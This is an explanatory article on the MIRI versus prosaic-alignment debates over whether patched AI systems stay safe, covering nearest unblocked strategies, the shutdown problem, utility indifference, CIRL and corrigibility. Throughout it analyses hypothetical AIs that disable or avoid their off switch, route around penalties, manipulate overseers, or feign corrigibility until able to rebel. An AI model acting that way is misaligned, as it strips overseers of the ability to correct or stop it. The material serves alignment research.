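# The 2021–2023 debates between MIRI and prosaic alignment researchers on whether patched AI systems stay safe

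## What the dispute was about and who took part

Between September 2021 and the end of 2023, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, argued in public with researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and other organizations about how hard it would be to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Developers who find a fault in an AI system can often train the system until the fault disappears, and much of the argument was about whether a system repaired this way would still behave well once it became much more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that it would. Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano and others thought the question was more open, and some of them thought the chances were good.

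In an online chat on 6 November 2021, recorded in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed a scenario in which DeepMind scales up a program like MuZero, its self-taught game player, until it starts to manipulate people. Yudkowsky expected the developers to notice this warning sign but have no real remedy, because "surface patches" would hide the sign without removing its cause. Shah asked why they could not train the system to act on human values. Yudkowsky answered that you cannot have an AI build a billion nanosystems (machines on the scale of molecules), label as bad the ones that wiped out humanity, and adjust the AI accordingly. A billion samples would mean a billion lethal systems, he said, and the method would fail even without that difficulty. Shah asked whether it would fail because of the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem, in which an AI blocked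 from one harmful strategy finds a similar one that is not blocked.

Yudkowsky said no to Shah's guess. He meant more direct obstacles, namely that the first output of a superintelligent system would kill the people meant to do the labelling, and that training has nothing to reinforce if the system never produces a good output. Shah's guess was still a natural one, because he had named a problem that Yudkowsky described years before and that explains why Yudkowsky distrusted repairs.

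### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose that an AI searches through possible plans and picks the one that scores highest for human happiness, which its programmers have defined as a certain state of the brain. It finds that giving people heroin scores 100, giving them cocaine scores 99, and helping them with their chores scores 10, so it picks heroin. The programmers, who wanted it to help with chores, subtract 100 points from any plan that involves heroin. The AI then picks cocaine, because the penalty doesn't change the measure of happiness that ranks both drugs far above chores. With only three plans, a second penalty on cocaine would lead the AI to pick chores. But if thousands of plans score between 10 and 100, the programmers have to think of every one and forbid it.

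The drug example comes from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, an explanatory website of the mid-2010s. In his longer version, the programmers forbid the known drugs, and the AI plans research into an unknown one. They forbid it to drug anyone by force, and it plans to pay humans to do so, then to advertise heroin to willing customers. In symbols, the AI in round *i* maximizes a goal Uᵢ, and its best available plan is Xᵢ. The programmers dislike Xᵢ and add a penalty Pᵢ, so the new goal is Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ. The AI then behaves acceptably for a while. When it becomes capable enough to consider new plans, it settles on Xᵢ₊₁, the smallest change to Xᵢ that escapes the penalty.

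In Yudkowsky's story, the AI goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage. Its next bad plan, altering people's brains so that they make their own opiates, appears only after it can stop the programmers from editing it. This delay matters a good deal for the later debate because a tester who examined the AI in the meantime would find nothing wrong.

He thought prohibitions fail like this only under certain conditions. The AI has to choose plans by their results, or by some other standard that a plan similar to the forbidden one would also meet. The setting also has to be too complex for anyone to list all the similar plans. In noughts and crosses, a program forbidden to use the centre square has no nearly identical square to use instead. Chess is far more complex, but programmers can define exactly what counts as winning, so they don't need an endless series of prohibitions. Nobody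 has a comparable definition of a good outcome for people.

Yudkowsky inferred from this that commercial pressure for today's system to show no visible faults would not lead to systems that stay safe after large gains in ability. On a companion Arbital page, *Patch resistance*, he made the stronger claim that whatever developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher one. He preferred an AI that acts only within approved kinds of plan to one that may do anything except what a list forbids.

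The drug story is a thought experiment, but there is at least one case from real software, which a reader recounted in the discussion under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep some tonnage out of battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's designs used warships as the tenders, which could then trade places with damaged ships at the front. The tournament directors changed the rules to slow the exchange, but by Lenat's account the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. In one of the new designs, a damaged ship sank itself to keep the fleet agile. Lenat had built Eurisko to look for advantages of this kind, so the case supports the claim about searching but is weak evidence about whether other AI systems will search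 in the same way.

### Patches written as rules and patches learned in training

A patch here means a change to an AI's goal, training or rules that removes one observed bad behaviour without changing what produced it. The penalty on heroin is a patch written as a rule. Developers of current AI systems write some rules but change behaviour mostly through training. In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of a system's answers and mark the better one. A second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people prefer, and the developers then adjust the first system over many rounds towards answers that the second model scores highly. When Yudkowsky asked for an example, Shah described a system that replies to tweets and emails while users judge the replies.

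Unlike a rule, training may teach a system something broader than the examples it is given. The LessWrong post illustrates this with a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, it breaks a blue one, they forbid that too, and so on for other colors. The post proposes giving the robot the whole list and having it infer what the prohibitions have in common, presumably that it should not break vases. One commenter found even the starting point unrealistic, because a child whose grandfather shouts at him over a white vase does not conclude that he may break the blue ones. The post leaves open whether the method extends to harder cases and whether the AI might instead learn to manipulate the person who supplies the prohibitions.

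Yudkowsky replied on Arbital to the learning proposal. He thought that human values, like the category "poisonous molecules," are simple to name but enormously complicated to specify, so no set of examples people could label would pin down all the ways a plan can be bad. The argument has force against a learner that starts from nothing. It is weaker against a system that has already learned human concepts from human writing, and the two sides came to disagree about how much weaker, among other things.

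By the definition above, feedback training is not a patch if it changes whatever produced the bad behaviour. Calling every trained fix a patch would therefore assume Yudkowsky's conclusion.

Christiano had raised a different objection in the comments on the same page. He agreed that a system told to maximize one thing, minus a list of exceptions, looked doomed, so he did not expect sensible people to build one. Yudkowsky suggested that their real disagreement was over whether advanced AI would search a rich space of plans for the highest-scoring one. Christiano hoped to avoid this with "approval agents", systems that take the actions an overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that such agents would turn out to do the same kind of maximizing once someone fully specified their design.

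### The participants

Yudkowsky began his career trying to build a superhuman AI and turned to safety when he saw how hard such a system might be to control, according to Transformer's *Book Review* of his later book with Soares. MIRI, which he co-founded, worked for years on the mathematics of reasoning and goals, including attempts to design corrigible AI, which would not resist correction or shutdown even if its builders had given it the wrong goals.

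His opponents mostly worked on prosaic alignment, the effort to use better training, oversight and testing to align AI built with roughly today's machine-learning methods. Christiano had argued for it in 2016. He reasoned that developers might reach human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that if so, researchers could start on the safety problem straight away.

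*Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, the introduction to the published logs, lists Shah of DeepMind, Ngo of OpenAI, Christiano of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Soares moderated the first conversations and often joined in. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, took part in some of them. According to *AI views and disagreements AMA*, the researchers who answered readers' questions at the end did so in a personal capacity.

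The two camps shared some important assumptions. Scott Alexander, reviewing the first conversation in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, noted that Ngo and Yudkowsky both accepted, at least for the sake of argument, that superintelligent AI might arrive soon and suddenly, that it could destroy the world, and that it was likely to go badly wrong unless someone took specific care. Christiano did not think fixes last forever either. In the closing discussion, hosted on LessWrong under the title *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, he said that alignment schemes that fail to scale typically work until the AI can outsmart or overpower the people overseeing it, and then break down.

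MIRI and Christiano disagreed about how much the arguments proved. In *AN #80*, an earlier issue of his alignment research newsletter, Shah observed that MIRI considered its arguments very strong, while Christiano found them plausible but far from conclusive and was more optimistic mainly because he was less certain.

The two sides also disagreed somewhat about method. Alexander reports that Yudkowsky compared his task to arguing with inventors of perpetual motion machines, who respond to each criticism by adding another pulley. The comparison implies that the researchers were patching their proposals much as they would patch an AI. Shah rejected it in the closing discussion, saying that he did try to break his own proposals and that he disagreed with Yudkowsky about what was wrong with them.

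### Pivotal acts and cruxes

To judge how capable an AI must become before a failed repair is fatal, Yudkowsky asked what the AI would be used for. His first conversation with Ngo, on 5 September 2021, began with his forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. He said that even if much else went well, only a few groups would have dangerous AGI for between three months and two years, and after that too many would have it for everyone to show restraint. Within that time, somebody would have to use AI to stop anyone else from building one that ends the world, which he called a pivotal act. His stock example was building self-replicating nanosystems that melt all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He said he did not plan to do this, and the example served to show how powerful an AI a pivotal act would require.

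Arbital's *Pivotal act* formally defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Curing cancer does not qualify, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged. Copying fifty researchers into computers and running them at ten thousand times normal speed would qualify, because they could spend decades or centuries on the alignment problem while little time passed outside.

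Yudkowsky sees little value in a repair that works only in a weak system, because he thinks a weak system cannot perform a pivotal act. Ngo and Shah have more hope that people will agree not to run the riskiest systems, in which case repairs would not have to work in systems as powerful.

Ngo proposed a pivotal act of his own, building an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would require an even more dangerous system than nanotechnology would. "Okay, this seems like a crux on my end," Ngo wrote. A person's crux is a point that would change their mind about the larger question if they changed their mind about it, so one side can have a crux that the other does not share. The participants kept looking for cruxes throughout the discussion.

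### The record

The conversations took place in Discord chatrooms, with some emails and shared documents added. MIRI's editors corrected typos, reworded a few confusing sentences and moved some messages so that replies followed what they answered, but removed nothing of substance except the names of people who did not want to be cited. *2021 MIRI Conversations* lists Bensinger as the editor who posted the series. The table below gives the dates of the chats from MIRI's index.

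| Date in 2021 | Main speakers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5–12 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Difficulty of alignment, pivotal acts |
| 14 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Gains in AI ability, and whether Yudkowsky's theory predicts anything |
| 14–15 September | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Gradual or sudden arrival of powerful AI |
| 18–20 September | Soares, Tallinn, Yudkowsky | How an AGI would think |
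| 20–24 September | Christiano, Cotra, Shulman, Yudkowsky | Pace of AI progress |
| 23 September–2 October | Many participants | Forecasting technology |
| 25 September | Ngo, with replies | Ngo's own view of the difficulty |
| 4 October | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Scientific reasoning and pivotal acts |
| 19 October–27 November | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions, human intelligence |
| 6–14 November | Shah, Yudkowsky | Why alignment might generalize less readily than ability |

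MIRI published the logs from November 2021 to 28 February 2022, according to its *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022). The question session followed on 2 March. The series is 198,846 words long by LessWrong's count.

After that the argument moved into essays. In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted a long list of reasons to expect disaster, and Christiano replied within the month. That summer Soares described the sharp left turn, his hypothesis that an AI's abilities will at some point generalize widely but its alignment will not. In 2023 other researchers wrote long rebuttals, several about whether we can learn anything about training AI from human evolution. By the end of the year both sides were arguing over what GPT-4 and similar language models had shown.

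On 6 November, Shah circulated a draft summary that referred to Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky asked people not to use that phrase unless he had used it himself, because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and someone else's questions would have led to different answers. In a note now at the head of the first log, he asked readers to write that he "replied that" something was so, and never that it was his key point. The request is fair to him, but it makes cruxes harder to find, because a critic who refutes one of these replies cannot tell how much of his pessimism depended on it. Shah raised this problem two days later. He asked whether the argument was one of several independent reasons for expecting doom, in which case refuting it would change almost nothing, or whether its failure would change Yudkowsky's whole outlook. Shah wrote that if he got no answer he would keep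 to the narrower wording, and *Alignment Newsletter #171* (Shah, 2022) refers to "his argument in this dialogue".

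## Before 2021: attempts to build an AI that accepts correction

MIRI began trying to design a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction, well before the 2021 conversations. This is difficult because an AI pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it if somebody switches the AI off or changes its goal. A sufficiently capable AI therefore has a reason to prevent both, even if it knows that its programmers gave it the wrong goal by mistake. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. He pointed out that this does not make the AI behave, because it can take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

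In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, with Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, stated the problem mathematically. They defined a corrigible AI as one that tolerates correction, preferably helps with it, and does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage. When it builds other systems or rewrites itself, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it.

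They considered penalizing each kind of bad behaviour, such as deceiving the programmers or blocking access to an off switch, but expected the AI to search for a way around each penalty, as in Yudkowsky's drug example. They thought nobody should build a system that runs such a search, even if the search were certain to fail. They compared adding penalties to putting a refrigerating element in a toaster because the heating coil burns the bread.

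### The shutdown problem

To study corrigibility in miniature, Soares and his co-authors modelled an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it, and the agent acts again. Two utility functions, which are rules that score outcomes, describe what it should do. The normal utility Uₙ is the programmers' first attempt at stating their goals, and it may be wrong. The shutdown utility Uₛ gives a high score for shutting down. The task is to combine them into one utility U that meets five requirements:

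- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent a press.
- It has no incentive to cause a press.
- It builds new agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it maximizes Uₙ.

The obvious combination is to use Uₙ when nobody presses the button and Uₛ when somebody does. Suppose the agent scores 10 for running normally and 0 for shutting down, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it disables the button, it loses 1 point but runs normally for certain, scoring 10 − 1 = 9, so an agent that maximizes its expected score will disable the button.

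Making shutdown more attractive can create the opposite problem, giving the agent a reason to get itself shut down. If shutdown is worth 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15, and making sure that somebody presses it is worth 20. An agent that cannot reach the button itself might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers press it. In this example, a shutdown value of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but if the agent then wins a lottery, it expects more from running and again has a reason to prevent shutdown.

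### The utility-indifference correction

Armstrong's technique, utility indifference, recalculates the balance for every action. When somebody presses the button after action *a*, the agent receives Uₛ plus a correction:

f(*a*) = E[Uₙ | no press; *a*] − E[Uₛ | press; *a*]

E stands for the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. When somebody presses the button, the correction gives the agent what it would have expected if nobody had pressed it, minus what it expects from shutdown. In the example, the correction for leaving the button alone is 10 − 0 = 10. The agent then scores 10 if nobody presses the button and 0 + 10 = 10 if somebody does, so leaving it alone is worth 10, while disabling it is still worth 9. The agent therefore leaves the button alone. If somebody presses it, the agent shuts down, because the correction is the same whatever it does afterwards and only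 Uₛ can still affect its choice.

Suppose this agent can take a bet that adds 1 to Uₙ if nobody presses the button and subtracts 100 from Uₛ if somebody does. If the chance of a press is 50%, the bet loses 49.5 on average. But if nobody presses the button, the agent scores 11. If somebody does, Uₛ falls to −100, the correction rises to 11 − (−100) = 111, and the agent again scores 11. Refusing would score 10, so the agent accepts. It would accept even if a press were 99% likely, because the probability of a press no longer affects the calculation. Soares and his co-authors proved more generally that, until it observes a press, the corrected agent acts exactly like a Uₙ-maximizer that believes no press will come.

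Their own example is a coin toss worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. The agent can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10 and builds it. In a more complex setting, an agent like this might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

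The correction also removes any reason for the agent to keep shutdown working. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery, and software that halts safely on command takes slightly more effort to write. The agent will not make that effort, however badly Uₛ scores machinery that keeps running, because the correction compensates the agent for that loss as well. Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin-toss problem. They were less hopeful about the machinery problem, because this compensation is central to how the technique works.

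The failure of this formula does not prove that corrigibility is impossible. The authors expected that the eventual solution would look nothing like a sum of two utilities, and they admitted that even defining a safe shutdown is hard for an AI in the middle of constructing a building. Their model also assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility, and much of the argument in autumn 2021 was about whether advanced AI would be such an agent. More recently, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to alter any goal so that it meets four of the five requirements, with an extension for the remaining one, about new agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since an AI about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown.

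### An AI that is unsure what people want

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, hoped that an AI would accept correction if it was unsure of its goal and knew that people could tell it more. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described a game, CIRL, between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The robot starts with a probability for each thing the human might want and revises these probabilities as it watches her act. A robot that sees her make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, without wanting any itself.

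In one of their examples, the human makes two items of office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, and the robot initially considers every split between 0 and 1 equally likely. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. If she does that here, the robot learns only that she prefers paperclips, so it estimates a paperclip's value at 0.75 and makes 90, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she hardly has a preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore does better by making the items that teach the robot her preferences than by making the two she values most.

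The group applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. Suppose it thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6 to her. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows what she wants will allow the action when it is worth 4 and switch the robot off when it is worth −6, so waiting is worth 2 on average. The robot leaves its off switch alone because it can learn from her decision whether the action is good for her. If it were already certain, it would gain nothing by waiting, and it would lose if she sometimes made mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, only an uncertain robot will keep the switch working.

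Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty would be enough to make an AI accept correction. In their example, programmers tell an AI to maximize people's inner satisfaction and let it find out what satisfies them. The AI has a reason to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI supported, works out a similar case with numbers. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal odds, depending on what the human wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, which would make the robot count the −50 as +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5,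 which outweighs anything she could gain in the others. Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the human can request the safe action, shut the robot down if it does anything else, and expect a value of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the point where she would give the command if it can. Carey tried a simple form of utility indifference, which failed whenever avoiding that point offered the robot any gain. He concluded that a shutdown button, which exists for cases where every other safeguard has failed, should depend on one small, verified piece of code rather than on the programmers having described all of the AI's uncertainty correctly.

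### When the AI has finished learning

The Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI that starts out deferring to people may also stop once it has learned what it can from them. Suppose an AI considers two accounts of what people want equally likely, and could score at most 100 under either. If it picks one and pursues it, it expects to score 50. People know which account is right but are less capable, and would score 60 on their own. If these were the only options, the AI would let people switch it off. But it could also avoid shutdown, watch people until it knows which account is right, and then score 100. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

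If one of the two accounts is correct, the outcome is mostly acceptable to people, but if both are wrong, it can be dangerous. Scott Alexander illustrated this in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) with an AI that aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to shut it down, and point out that it does not yet know the colour. It asks them, they answer red, and it no longer needs them. Making the AI believe that it learns nothing from watching people would not solve the problem, because it would then have no reason to think that people would do better without it.

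Stuart Russell, a co-author of the 2016 paper and the founder of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, replied to Alexander that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its programmers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He added that an AI whose goal was 0.1% off would still give people at least 99.9% of what they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answered that the AI does not have to be certain, because it stops learning once gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile. He thought that any learning rule people now know how to write down would leave the AI with values far from human ones at that point. Even with a perfect rule, he said, people would still be unable to stop the AI, although they would not need to.

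Alexander thought the crux of their disagreement was whether the AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want. The deference argument leaves that question open, because it shows that uncertainty protects people only while the AI expects to learn more from them. The programmers therefore have to get the learning rule right, or nearly right, before they start.

### Christiano's basin of attraction

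Christiano thought that nearly right might be good enough. In June 2017 he published an essay also titled *Corrigibility*. He used the word more broadly than MIRI had, for an AI that helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Shah and Yudkowsky argued over the word's meaning in November 2021. Christiano proposed "act-based" agents, which serve their user's short-term preferences. The approval agents he had discussed with Yudkowsky on Arbital are one kind. When the user presses the off button, an act-based agent turns off because the user prefers that at that moment. It needs no new evidence about the user's deeper values, and nobody has to balance its incentives.

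Christiano argued that an AI can predict that a person wants the off button to work and does not want to be lied to, even without an accurate model of that person's values. He expected such predictions to improve as AI became more capable, and developers to see how good they were long before the stakes were high. He also argued that an AI with only a rough idea of its user's preferences would still know that the user wants it to have a better one. It would therefore help to correct itself and would build successors more corrigible than itself. He called this a broad basin of attraction, because systems that start anywhere within a wide region would move towards acceptable behaviour. Small errors would then be corrected, whereas in MIRI's picture any error would lead to failure.

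If Christiano is right, training only has to bring an AI close enough to corrigibility that it helps people find its remaining faults, including those that a patch has hidden rather than fixed. He thinks CIRL does not offer this, because an AI that infers slightly wrong long-term values and then pursues them becomes its user's adversary.

Christiano called his essay "rambling" and did not present its argument as a proof. He granted that some small changes to a mind would throw it off course, and that corrigibility learned from training cannot itself protect against failures of that training. Yudkowsky wanted a principle simple enough for people to write down and check. He feared that an AI that seemed corrigible while it was less intelligent than humans might interpret the same principle in some extreme way once it was more intelligent. Christiano expected corrigibility to shape how the AI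 reasons, leaving no separate principle for it to reconsider. He gave researchers about a 50% chance of finding a clean and useful concept of corrigibility.

A later critique, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, identifies the disagreement more precisely. Under the original idea of corrigibility, engineers can keep improving the rest of an AI because it lets them, so there is a kind of basin of attraction around its other properties, but not around corrigibility itself, which they have to get right. Christiano claims that the AI would also help repair its corrigibility, which it would do only if it already cared about the user's wishes in roughly the right way.

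### The 2018 exchange on amplification

Christiano also proposed a procedure for building such an AI, called iterated amplification. As *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* describes it, the procedure starts with a human and a simple AI. In the amplification step, the human works with many copies of the AI to solve harder problems than the human could alone. In the distillation step, developers train a new AI to do this team's work faster. The human then works with copies of the new AI, and the cycle repeats. Christiano hoped to keep each AI aligned by building it with the help of its slightly weaker, aligned predecessor.

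Yudkowsky wrote his objections in March 2018, and MIRI published them in May with Christiano's replies. In an earlier conversation, Christiano had described a very large team whose members each work for one day and pass messages, with nobody seeing the whole. Yudkowsky objected that the members' good intentions have no effect on a computation that none of them understands. He argued that people who can learn algebra in a day, but not calculus, might together carry out an advanced method for training neural networks without being able to tell whether somebody was using it for good or evil. Christiano agreed that well-meaning members can run a harmful computation. But he replied that misalignment is "the result of specific optimization pressures", and that he hoped to make the team more capable without introducing any. He suspected that they really disagreed about whether people can break hard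 thinking into small pieces, and he suggested finding simple tasks to test this.

Yudkowsky next objected that tests cannot easily rule out unwanted side effects. If developers train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube, they can easily check that a program solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile-phone signals. He saw that an exact imitation of a trustworthy human would avoid this problem because it would have only the human's properties, and this was what interested him most in Christiano's work. But he thought that imitating a person so faithfully was harder than outperforming one, just as a person without pencil and paper cannot imitate a pocket calculator, so developers would already need a dangerously powerful AI to create the imitation. Language models have since learned to imitate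 human writing much more readily than this suggests, although Yudkowsky wanted an imitation that would also keep a person's good character under strange conditions.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was not plausible and said he did not rely on it. He planned to have a more capable overseer examine the reasoning of the AI in training, and to search for the situations in which that AI would behave worst. He wrote that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could produce an aligned superintelligence only if the developers already had one. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use.

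The discussion continued later that year in comments on a guide to Christiano's plan. Yudkowsky wrote that corrigibility is probably simpler to specify than human values but "anti-natural", meaning that almost any effective way of thinking leads away from it. He compared it to the belief that 51 is a prime number (it is 3 × 17). A superintelligence that held this belief and was otherwise sound might be possible, but training one from labelled examples would work against everything else it learned about arithmetic. He also expected training to leave "weird squiggles", odd exceptions in what the AI had learned, which would show up once the AI met unusual inputs it had created.

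In response, Christiano proposed continuing to train the AI on whatever unusual inputs it actually produced. He said he could tolerate ordinary errors as long as the AI never failed in a way that people could not recover from, and that it could leave a wide margin around such failures. Another commenter suspected that the broad basin contained only systems that seem corrigible until they are able to rebel. Christiano replied that a system waiting to rebel is outside the basin. His argument implied that a system would leave the basin through a distinct failure, not by slow decay, and that developers could look for this failure by searching for inputs that trigger it or by examining the system's internal workings. Neither man could point to a test that would show whether such a search would work on an AI that was hiding its intentions.

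In the same thread, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky seemed mostly to be asking whether an AI trained to be corrigible in one situation would still be corrigible in a new one. Christiano had numbered this question 3, and he wrote, "I don't care about question 3." He later called that statement much too strong and explained that his plan did not rely on that kind of generalization, although many other approaches to building AI do.

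## September 2021: Ngo and Yudkowsky on confining a strong planner

In 2018 Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued about whether developers could train an AI to accept correction. When Ngo met Yudkowsky online on 5 September 2021, he wanted to know whether an AI had to be so dangerous that it needed that much correction. Ngo agreed that people would find it very hard to align an arbitrarily capable AI. But he thought AIs might do most of the alignment work themselves, because they could become very good at mathematics, science and alignment research while they still lacked the drives and persistence needed to seize power.

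This was why Ngo had proposed alignment research as a pivotal act. Yudkowsky thought it too dangerous because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo asked why this would be dangerous if the AI was only solving intellectual problems. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, however the programmers describe the task in their code comments.

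### Ngo's case for capable AI that is less agentic

Ngo used "agentic" to mean, roughly, having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them for a long time. He and Yudkowsky agreed on several reasons why evolution made humans this way. Our ancestors had to move around all day to survive. Genes also carry little knowledge, so each person has to relearn what their parents knew. Ngo thought this bottleneck had made people better at novel tasks and more agentic. Training a neural network on mathematics reproduces neither condition. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could already do some reasoning without showing much agency. Ngo said he would have been much less optimistic if language models had needed training in complex simulated environments before they could reason.

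Ngo added that evolution has optimized human brains very little for science. He argued that it should therefore be much easier for an AI to match Einstein at science than to reach the same level at taking over the world, which is closer to what humans evolved to do. Yudkowsky accepted this as literally true in a broad sense, but replied that Ngo would overestimate how far developers could push scientific ability on its own until he knew what the two abilities have in common.

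### Red cars and blue cars

Suppose developers want an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones, so they train it only on red cars. It will also be able to drive blue cars, because steering and braking work the same way whatever the colour. The developers could perhaps train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still have the ability.

Yudkowsky thought the same was true of proving theorems, chipping stone handaxes and manipulating people. A mind that learned any of these in a general enough way would use what he called deep problem-solving patterns, which would carry over to the other tasks. Each task involves searching possible actions for ones whose predicted results score well. He called this consequentialist reasoning, whatever mechanism does the search.

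Yudkowsky's evidence came partly from humans, who design cars although no part of the brain evolved for it. He also cited his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training for many domains. GPT-3 was simpler in design and generalized more widely than Yudkowsky had argued for. Ngo agreed that this counted against Hanson, but thought it also counted somewhat against Yudkowsky, since GPT-3 reasoned without pursuing goals. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 worked by combining a huge number of memorized shallow patterns, and he suspected that nobody would reach AGI just by making such models larger.

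Car colour is an extreme example, because driving does not depend on it. The comparison explains what Yudkowsky believed about theorem proving and taking over the world, but it is not evidence that the two are that closely related. Ngo asked him what they have in common. Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining this to anyone, and argued that people who cannot see the shared machinery will predictably think abilities are more separate than they are. Ngo replied that people who don't know how abilities work also tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that any being able to see could also hear. Because ignorance can mislead people in both directions, pointing to it could not settle how closely the abilities are related.

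### Theorem proving and alignment research

Ngo's first test case was an AI trained to prove theorems, perhaps with a second system setting it problems. He expected that it could far surpass humans without having any goals about the real world. Yudkowsky thought this was possible. He imagined aliens who would give us an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. He thought a fairly shallow mind might find the proof by learning a vast number of patterns through self-play and searching deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He said he would immediately switch to this line of research if a proof could save the world, but he knew of no theorem that would.

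He thought alignment research was harder to do safely, partly because people have to understand and judge the results, whereas a computer can check a proof. An AI doing science also has to form hypotheses about the real world, which requires modeling it. If it designs experiments, it has to search for arrangements of the world that will have particular consequences, which is already a kind of planning.

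Ngo saw modelling the world as a matter of degree. He argued that an AI reading a file of particle collider results needs to do much less of this than a person moving around in a body, and may not need to know that it is an AI. Yudkowsky granted that an AI might be less dangerous if it analysed only data it had no part in producing. But he thought the underlying machinery mattered more than how much the AI used it. For someone in the 16th century, he said, making one mRNA vaccine would be about as difficult as making millions. He also couldn't think of a pivotal act that required only analysing existing data.

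Later that month, commenting on a document by Ngo, Yudkowsky wrote that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended. Ngo also expected AI to produce such proofs, so one would be little evidence for either man's view over the other's.

### Short attention spans and obedience

Ngo next suggested that an AI might lack the persistence to carry out a long plan. Developers could train it on scientific experiments that last a few hours or days. It might become very good at them but lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because training had never rewarded long-term memory. GPT-3 lost track in a similar way when writing long texts.

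Yudkowsky already counted such a limit among the tactics that would make a pivotal act less dangerous, though not safe. He warned that information about the past can leak around the limit if it affects anything the AI can still access. He also mentioned the language model Transformer-XL. As he recalled, its developers had trained it on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and found that it could handle about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold extension, and Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by a hundredfold one. At those ratios, an AI trained on one-day experiments might stay coherent for ten days, or for more than three months.

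A limit also works only while people leave it in place. Yudkowsky expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AGI that would destroy the world if somebody ran it with more computing power. He also kept asking what anyone would do with an AI weakened in this way, arguing that a rock is very safe but can't save the world.

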